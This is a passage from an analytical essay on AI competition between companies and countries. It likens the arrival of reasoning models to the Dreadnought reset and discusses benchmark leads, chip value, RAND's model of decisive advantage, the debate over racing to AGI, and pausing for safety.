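| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 26 December 2024 | ordinary | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | reasoning | 139.7 |
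| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | reasoning | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | ordinary | 137.6 |

Epoch AI finds that the best ordinary models improved by about six points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the best of them by 6.6 points at release, so the new method was worth slightly more than a year of progress at the old rate.

OpenAI devalued some of its own work this way. Five months after o1-mini, it released GPT-4.5, a very large ordinary model that scored only one point more than o1-mini and five less than o1. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes that OpenAI also found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster". GPT-4.5 was in much the same position as the two Lord Nelsons, which joined the fleet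 in 1908 as the best ships of a type that Dreadnought had already overtaken.

DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, fared better. DeepSeek put it through the new kind of second-stage training and had the result, R1, on sale 25 days after V3, with a score 6.6 points higher. Amodei thinks this step was probably very cheap. A good ordinary model was still useful after the change because it was the most valuable thing a company could bring to the new method. A wooden battleship in 1861 was likewise still useful if it could be armoured.

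R1 appeared four months after o1-preview and five weeks after o1, and its score lies between theirs. OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1, but Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that rivals didn't need an explanation, because the release itself answered the main question. Researchers had long suspected that letting a model work longer on a problem would help, but nobody knew whether the gains would continue at larger scale. Once o1 showed that they did, rivals knew where to put their effort. The Admiralty revealed far less to Germany by launching Dreadnought, since the Germans already had their own all-big-gun design.

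Rivals can also learn from a model directly through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers another company's model gives. Arbel and Tokson report that DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. They also cite Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic competes with all three, and Amodei's essay, written earlier, took no position on such reports. If the claim is right, a company that sells access to its best model also gives rivals a way to copy part of it.

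### Amodei's "crossover point"

Amodei published his essay about a week after R1 came out. Nvidia's shares had fallen about 17%, because many investors concluded that good AI no longer needed so many chips. He thought the opposite was true. He had an interest in the matter, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for tighter American controls on chip sales to China.

He argued that spending on the new second stage brought huge gains at first because nobody had spent much on it yet. Going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for a big improvement, so for a while any company with a strong ordinary model, rich or not, could produce a good reasoning model. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, as companies moved on to spending hundreds of millions and then billions on that stage. Similarly, Britain's lead over Germany was thin in the winter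 of 1908–9 because building rates had not yet had time to affect the size of the two fleets.

Amodei also doubted that DeepSeek's V3 was unusually cheap. He accepted DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for the final training run, but noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost only a few tens of millions and that V3 performed close to the level of American models seven to ten months older. With costs falling fourfold a year and V3 somewhat weaker than the American models, he thought it would have been normal for V3 to cost eight times less. According to press reports, DeepSeek also had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the big American companies had.

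The forecast looks right about spending. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a second stage that began at $2 million would cost $200 million after eight months, about Epoch AI's illustrative figure for pre-training GPT-4.5. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than another year.

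Whether poorer companies fell behind is less clear. The next table compares the best American and Chinese scores in Epoch AI's data. The last column gives the time since an American model first beat the Chinese score.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 3.0 | 1 |
| 1 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | 6.6 | 7½ |
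| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | 10.7 | 5 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5.2 | 4 |

Amodei was right that R1's closeness would not last. The gap in points more than tripled over the following 15 months, and DeepSeek did worse than the Chinese average. Its V4-Pro, released the day after GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 12.5 points lower. Moonshot, another Chinese company, then halved the gap with its Kimi K3.

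He was wrong if he meant that only a few companies would still be able to make good reasoning models. Four Chinese companies each released a model that scored above GPT-5 within a year of GPT-5's release. The Chinese lag in 2026, measured in months, was also not unusually long. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average. R1's one-month lag in the table falls below that range because R1 scored so close to both o1-preview and o1 that a small revision of the index changes its lag from one month to four.

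The H200 decision of December 2025 also loosened the export controls that Amodei wanted, so his forecast did not get a clean test. If Chinese companies keep closing the gap, it will be hard to tell how much is due to better methods and how much to more chips.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI found in July 2026 that GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

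Epoch AI's list of record-setting models counts models, not companies, so it is a little misleading to say the lead "changed hands" with each entry. The list has 17 entries from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and in eight cases OpenAI replaced its own model. A model's lead lasted weeks, but OpenAI had the top model for 668 of those 831 days, or 80% of the time, compared with 15% for Anthropic and 5% for Google.

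Some changes in the lead are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI's margin of error is typically plus or minus two or three points, and many models took the lead by less than that. In the July edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, and in a later edition it was 0.8 points behind. Public opinion can also differ from the index. Quartz reports that OpenAI's chance of having the best model fell from 75% to 14% on betting markets within an hour of GPT-5's release in August 2025, because early users found silly mistakes. GPT-5 still led the index for the next two months.

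The new method has made every model become outdated sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, and notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI therefore shortened the useful life of its own products as well as its competitors'.

Another measure of how long a lead lasts is how soon people can get the same thing free. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points, Epoch AI found in May. An eight-point gap amounts to only four months because the leading models improved unusually fast that winter, by nearly nine points between November and April. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market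 advantage with a model it stopped improving.

### Why the chips kept their value

GPT-5, OpenAI's best model when it was released in 2025, almost certainly took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but this doesn't prove that compute had lost its importance. Epoch AI explains the drop with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training makes up for cutting pre-training to $20 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

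By that reckoning, GPT-4.5's replacement cost fell to about 11% of what OpenAI had paid, whereas a recent pre-dreadnought kept much more of its value in 1906. At Amodei's fourfold annual decline, ordinary progress would have taken about 20 months to cut the cost that far. So the new method brought the loss forward by about a year and a half. Epoch AI calls its figures rough and says they vary with the test.

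Other models show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and that training DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 took less than a fifth as many, yet the updated R1 scored nearly 16 points higher. Epoch AI also estimates, more speculatively, that xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher.

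But OpenAI did not need fewer chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of OpenAI's plans that the company's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Most of the 2024 compute went to experiments. The new training stage needed many experiments, especially with large models, and OpenAI had neither the time nor enough chips to run them for GPT-4.5. This is one reason it did not apply the new stage to that model. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to need more compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to use the new method at full scale.

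By the arithmetic for the battle fleets, a reset leaves a leader no worse off if its head start is at least as long as the extra building time it loses. A navy that builds steadily and keeps its ships for 20 years owns ships worth about ten years of building, allowing for wear. If models halve in value every six months, a company that spends steadily on them owns models worth less than nine months of spending. If its spending also grows as fast as OpenAI's did from 2024 to 2025, the figure falls to six months.

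If a reset cut old models to 11% of their value, such a leader could then lose at most about five and a half months more work than a follower with no models. DeepSeek did have models, so the real difference was smaller, and OpenAI's head start of about four months with o1 was probably enough to cover it. The calculation adds models up like ships, but a company mostly sells its newest one. Counting only the newest model would make the old stock smaller still.

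The leader's main advantage is in chips, which determine how fast each side can rebuild after a reset. The Modern War Institute says that the largest American technology companies spend about five times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese counterparts. It also counts over 4,000 data centres in America and about 400 in China, though these counts don't measure size. Data centres also need a great deal of electricity, and China has more than twice America's generating capacity.

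### What would contradict this

The strongest contrary evidence would be a method that ran badly on the chips companies already own. Today's AI chips suit the arithmetic that transformers need. If a successor worked best on other hardware, the largest buyers of chips would lose the most, and their data centres would be like the Kiel Canal after 1906, which was still useful but too narrow for the new ships. The change to reasoning models also shifted the relative value of chips, though mildly and in favour of some older ones. Amodei notes that the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China at the time, was poor for training but good for running a model. Reinforcement learning involves running a model repeatedly to produce attempts, so the H20 was probably worth more after o1 than before.

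A method that needed little compute would be just as damaging to the argument. Arbel and Tokson think that o1 was partly such a case. In their view, the American lead before o1 rested on chips, data and money, and o1 moved the contest to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. The writer Dan Wang similarly warned in his 2025 letter on China, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, that unless America built more power stations and factories, China might do better once compute was no longer the main bottleneck. If they are right, companies with few chips should stay close behind for a long time after a new method appears. The gap grew for 15 months after R1, which counts against them, but it narrowed with Kimi K3, and they would expect to see more results like that.

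If a company again held first place for a year with one model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, models would have become longer-lived assets, and a new method that made them obsolete would destroy more value. If ChatGPT's users moved to another service within a few months of a new method, a breakthrough could wipe out a lead in users as well as in models, and the company with most of the users would have the most to lose.

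None of this has had a proper test since o1. Every model that set a record on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026 was a reasoning model. The best-known candidate for the next method is Nested Learning, which Google described in a paper in November 2025. It treats a model as several learning processes that run at different speeds, so that the model can learn new material without forgetting the old. Quartz reports that some researchers compared the paper to the one on the transformer, which Google also published.

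## Whether an AI lead could be lost before it became decisive

A company that loses first place in AI can usually hope to win it back, as Google did in 2025. Some people think this will stop being true once a country or company builds sufficiently advanced AI, because the first to do so will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If they are right, the lead matters most at that moment, and a new method that arrived shortly before could change who holds it.

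### The claim and its premises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014 as having advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the argument that people build on it before they attack it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means for them a system at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. In their account, people who want to race towards it assume four things:

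1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not has a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing too, or soon will be.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Proponents reason that AGI could do most or all labour, so large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up economic and technological progress, and the resulting superiority would become military superiority. Many also expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which do the same again faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on the coming decade reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Donald Trump wrote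 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

The argument that today's leader should hurry depends on a fifth premise, that a lead in today's method will carry over to whatever method eventually produces AGI. Proponents seldom state this premise, and a reset would make it false. The second premise, that the first to reach AGI wins everything, could still be true. If it is true and resets also happen, the leader should be more worried, because a rival with the right idea could win from behind.

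Proponents of the Dreadnought comparison usually talk about countries, but since 2023 the lead in AI has mostly changed hands between American companies. A new method that moved first place from OpenAI to Google would matter a great deal to both companies but barely affect the balance between the United States and China. America could lose its lead only if a foreign developer benefited from the change.

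### RAND's model of when a lead lasts

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, has made the most explicit attempt to model when an early lead grows and when it fades. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) follows two economies, a leader and a follower, after AGI arrives, and asks when economic forces alone would make the leader's advantage grow until the follower could no longer catch up. He leaves open the broader question of whether the leader could dominate its rivals by force.

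The model tracks the gap between the two in the quality of their AI, in how widely their economies use it, in hardware, and in some runs in ordinary capital such as factories. Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means parity and 0.7 means about two to one. If chips are plentiful and the leader's initial advantage has ended, the quality gap *x* and the use gap *z* change each year at the rates

*x*′ = *gx* + *βz* and *z*′ = *ρx* − *dz*.

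Here *g* is the effect of a technical lead on its own growth. If *g* is negative, followers copy faster than the leader pulls away, and a value of −0.14 would halve the gap in five years. If *g* is positive, better AI helps to build better AI and the lead feeds itself. The term *β* measures how much the leader learns from wider use, *ρ* how much better AI increases use, and *d* how fast a gap in use closes by itself. (Sytsma writes λ for *g* and for −*d*.)

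The lead grows whenever *βρ* > −*gd*. This always holds when *g* is positive, and it can hold when *g* is negative if learning from use is strong enough. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, *g* is −0.25, *d* is 0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. *βρ* is then 0.005 and −*gd* is 0.0625, so the gap closes. In his "flywheel" example, *g* is −0.2, *d* is 0.2, and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. *βρ* is then 0.81 and −*gd* is 0.04, so the gap grows even though rivals copy quickly. When chips are scarce, use cannot grow faster than hardware, but the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, and this loop can also make the lead grow.

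Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, choosing the coefficients at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a temporary advantage lasting from three months to two years. Investment responded to productivity at once in half the runs and responded slowly in the other half. The table gives the share of runs in which the gap tended to close, and the share in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

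| Length of initial advantage | Gap closes, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. In the remaining runs (about 28%), the lead was growing, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

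These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew *g* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five runs out of eight. In those runs the technical lead was self-reinforcing from the start, and in this model such a lead always grows. In the other three-eighths, the gap closed a little more than half the time, as calculated from his table. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive *g*.

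The top of the range also depends on several guesses. Sytsma assumed that AI software now doubles its efficiency every six months, that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards quality, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after rivals had copied what they could. Together these give about 0.5. How much of the speed-up the leader would keep is very nearly the question at issue, and if it kept only a tenth, the same calculation would give about 0.2.

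He also tested how late a follower could still act. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, the follower began what he calls full-stack denial, which restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its spending on hardware. At medium strength, this prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5% of runs with a negative *g* but only 6.2% of runs with a positive *g*. Acting earlier helped, but even strong denial started early worked only about a quarter of the time against a self-reinforcing lead.

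The model also leaves out alignment failures, in which AI systems do not do what their makers intend, and assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. Sytsma shows that a lead can still grow without complete replacement.

### What a reset would do in that model

Sytsma's equations are smooth, and he notes that they do not represent the sudden jumps that breakthroughs could cause. The hand calculation below illustrates the effect of such a jump, but it is not one of his results.

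If the lead is growing, it eventually settles into growing at a steady rate *s*, and its size is then proportional to *x* + *cz*, where

*s* = ½[*g* − *d* + √((*g* + *d*)² + 4*βρ*)] and *c* = (*s* − *g*)/*ρ*.

So *c* is the weight of a lead in use compared with a lead in quality. If the two gaps are equal when a new method wipes out the lead in quality but leaves the lead in use, the leader keeps the fraction *c*/(1 + *c*) of its long-run advantage. The first two rows below use Sytsma's sample settings, without his limits on chips. The third uses the top of his range for *g* and the middle of his ranges for the rest.

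| Setting | *g* | *d* | *β* and *ρ* | *c* | Share of lead kept | Delay to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flywheel | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.0 year |
| Slow intelligence explosion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 29% | 8.7 years |
| Fast intelligence explosion | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 34% | 1.4 years |

A reset takes away more of the lead when the lead comes mainly from AI improving itself. Where wide use also sustains the lead, the leader's customers, data and income carry over and rebuild its technical lead. But in the two faster settings, the leader regains its former lead within a year and a half, so a reset late in such a race might delay the outcome without changing it. The calculation favors the leader by assuming that users stay through the change, since AI users can switch easily.

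### How far ahead is far enough

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts that AI leads last at all. His paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) lists three reasons people give for expecting lasting leads: the cost of large data centres, American controls on exports of advanced chips, and the difficulty customers would have leaving a platform with AI built into it. He counters with figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment, compared with China's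 $9.3 billion.

Abiri attributes the loss of AI leads mostly to falling costs, published models and researchers who change jobs. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. In 2023 developers released about two-thirds of new general-purpose models openly.

Abiri's figures stop a few weeks after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, when the gap was unusually small and about to widen again. Scores on a fixed test also bunch together as models approach full marks, which probably accounts for some of the narrowing on the knowledge test. Rivals do catch up with any given model within months, as Abiri says, but the best Chinese model has usually stayed some months behind the best American one. The American lead has therefore been small but lasting. Abiri allows that giving up safety rules for such a lead could be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive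 benefits, so his case depends on how much a lead of a few months can achieve.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a small lead in AI may not bring much advantage. If AI progress is divided into numbered levels, people who want to race seem to assume that at some level AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue it is at least as plausible that the owner would need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and concluded that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. A country's strength would still depend on how many drones and other weapons it had, and robots that could build them quickly are improving slowly. A nuclear-armed rival would be even harder to dominate.

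The leads that followed earlier resets were not decisive. Britain's nearly three-year head start with Dreadnought did not let it dominate anyone, and America's large lead in long-range warheads in 1975 did not make it safe to attack the Soviet Union.

Rivals would also try to close the gap by force or theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are at about level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security and could not reach level four or five in a few months. The top level can resist the most determined attacks by powerful states. A state that could steal the leader's model and had the skill to use it would never be far behind. A state that feared imminent defeat might sabotage data centres or fire missiles at them. Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. They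 also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

Those who think a short lead could be decisive answer most of this by arguing that, in an intelligence explosion, a leader with a head start of a few months could pass through many levels of capability before anyone copied the first. Sytsma summarises two other arguments that do not need a sudden jump. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could come from gradual progress, and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

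Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion would make it more likely that nobody controlled the AI, in which case nobody would have the advantage. This makes a lead less valuable, but it does not show that a leader who kept control would fall short of dominance. They accept that none of their points is conclusive. The strongest is probably the one about numbered levels, because it holds unless progress becomes much faster than it has been.

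### Three ways a new method could arrive

In the first case, the leader finds the new method and can run it on chips it already owns. The leader gains, as Britain did from its 13.5-inch guns in 1912, and loses little, because its chips, staff and users carry over. Rivals may come close for a while, as DeepSeek did after o1, but the side with more chips should then pull ahead again. A current lead is most likely to become decisive in this case, since the leader would both start ahead and build faster.

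A laggard that finds a better method for the same chips gains at first, by an amount that depends on how good the method is. By Abiri's figure, China has about a tenth of America's computing capacity, so even a discovery that made training ten times as efficient, which Amodei thinks happens only very occasionally, would only bring the two countries level. A single company could pull ahead. If DeepSeek had a third of a rival's chips, as Amodei's estimate allows, the same discovery would give it the equivalent of more than three times the rival's compute. These calculations don't hold if the new method can do things that the old one cannot do at any scale.

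The laggard would also have to keep the method to itself, because publishing it would hand it to the companies with the most chips. Even a secret might not last long, since the leader could copy the method once it knew roughly what to look for, as rivals did after o1. The leader would then recover, much as Britain overtook France in ironclads. But if the discovery came close to the decisive level, a few months in front might be enough. In the RAND equations, the original leader stays ahead in the long run only if the laggard's new lead in quality is less than *c* times the leader's lead in use. In the flywheel setting, the laggard's lead in quality has to equal the leader's lead in use before the laggard wins. In either intelligence explosion, the laggard needs a lead only about half as large, or less.

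A method that needed far less compute would help the laggard more, but not necessarily enough for it to catch up. If more compute still made the new method work better, the leader could use its spare chips to train larger models and run more experiments. Even if extra training brought no gains, the leader could still put more AI systems to work, because it would have more chips to run them. Its hardware advantage would disappear only if a small number of chips were enough for both training and running the systems. Many developers could then reach the front, as Brazil briefly did by ordering a battleship from Armstrong, and it would be hard for any one to stay far enough ahead to dominate the others. It would also be harder to stop a dangerous project by agreement or sabotage, because there would be no large data centre to watch.

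Of all these cases, today's leader has most to lose from a method that needs different hardware, which would hurt whoever had spent most on the old kind. The advantage would go to whoever could design and make the new machines soonest, and money, electricity and engineers would matter more than existing data centres. The change would be slow. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. The first mover could therefore lead by years, as Britain did in 1906, and a rival could not catch up by stealing a file. China would benefit from its larger generating capacity, though American companies have more money to spend.

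### Where the comparison with battleships fails

A second dreadnought took about as much steel and labour as the first. Training an AI model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. A leader could run a new model on every suitable chip it owned within days, so a short lead in AI could be worth more than a lead of the same length was to a navy. A thief who stole the model could do the same with its own chips. Nobody could steal a battleship, and German designers who knew what Dreadnought looked like still needed years to build a rival.

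Theft and publication make an AI head start shorter than a naval one, while the leader's ability to copy its model instantly makes that head start more useful. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but they do not always cancel out, because a rival with few chips gets much less from a stolen model than its owner does.

AI may also speed up its own development, which no battleship could. Suppose a rival is four months behind and automated research makes progress four times as fast for both sides, starting four months later for the rival. The rival is still four months behind, but each side now makes as much progress in four months as it once made in 16, so the gap in ability is four times as large. If the speed-up grows with ability, the gap keeps widening.

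If better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than rivals gain from copying and theft, the leader's head start grows, and only a breakthrough that comes early or from a rival is likely to undo it. Otherwise, each method gives only a temporary lead, and a country can stay ahead only by finding the next method or outbuilding everyone else. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI self-improvement are arguably already visible in how much AI engineering relies on AI programming tools, but this reliance does not show that the leader gains more from such tools than its rivals do.

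### Spending a lead on safety

A developer with a lead can give up some of it by slowing down to make its systems safer. One reason to do so, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that if racing makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. They also point out that tests for dangerous abilities are of little use to a developer that cannot stop when a test finds them.

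In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, since a company that stops alone may only hand first place to a less careful one. But the typical lead of a top model since early 2024 has been about seven weeks. If a significant lead means much more than that, the condition for pausing will seldom be met, and it is least likely to be met in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest.

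The possibility of a reset changes this calculation, though none of these sources explains how. Suppose that new methods wipe out leads at random, on average once every two years. A lead saved for a year then has a 39% chance of being lost before it is used, which is a reason to use some of it for safety work now. But safety research may be most useful near the dangerous level, when there are highly capable systems to study and to help with the work. A developer that paused could also miss the next method, although it could reduce that risk by stopping only its largest training runs while its researchers kept working. It would keep its chips and staff, and much of what it lost would be a lead in models that a reset might have destroyed anyway.

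If everyone joined a pause, nobody would lose their lead. Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for others, and that Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment. The other two proposals need rivals to agree, and breakthroughs that reset the leader's advantage make such agreements harder to write. A limit on the size of training runs would do little about a method that needed only small ones. An agreement would probably also have to cover what the systems can do, which is harder to check than how many chips a company is using.

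Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game between two countries to show why agreement is difficult and how doubts about a decisive lead would help. They first score the outcomes as people who favour racing see them. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. They then lower the score for racing together to 1, because of the dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3, because being first might not be decisive. A country now gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, though it still does better by racing if its rival races. The scores show only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another.

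They leave the last score at 0, but a possible reset is a reason to raise it. A country that held back while its rival raced might still recover if a new method arrived before the rival's lead became decisive. If that chance made the outcome better than a dangerous race, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced. Whether the chance is large enough depends on how soon the rival would reach the decisive level. A country that expects this within a year or two has little reason to count on a reset.
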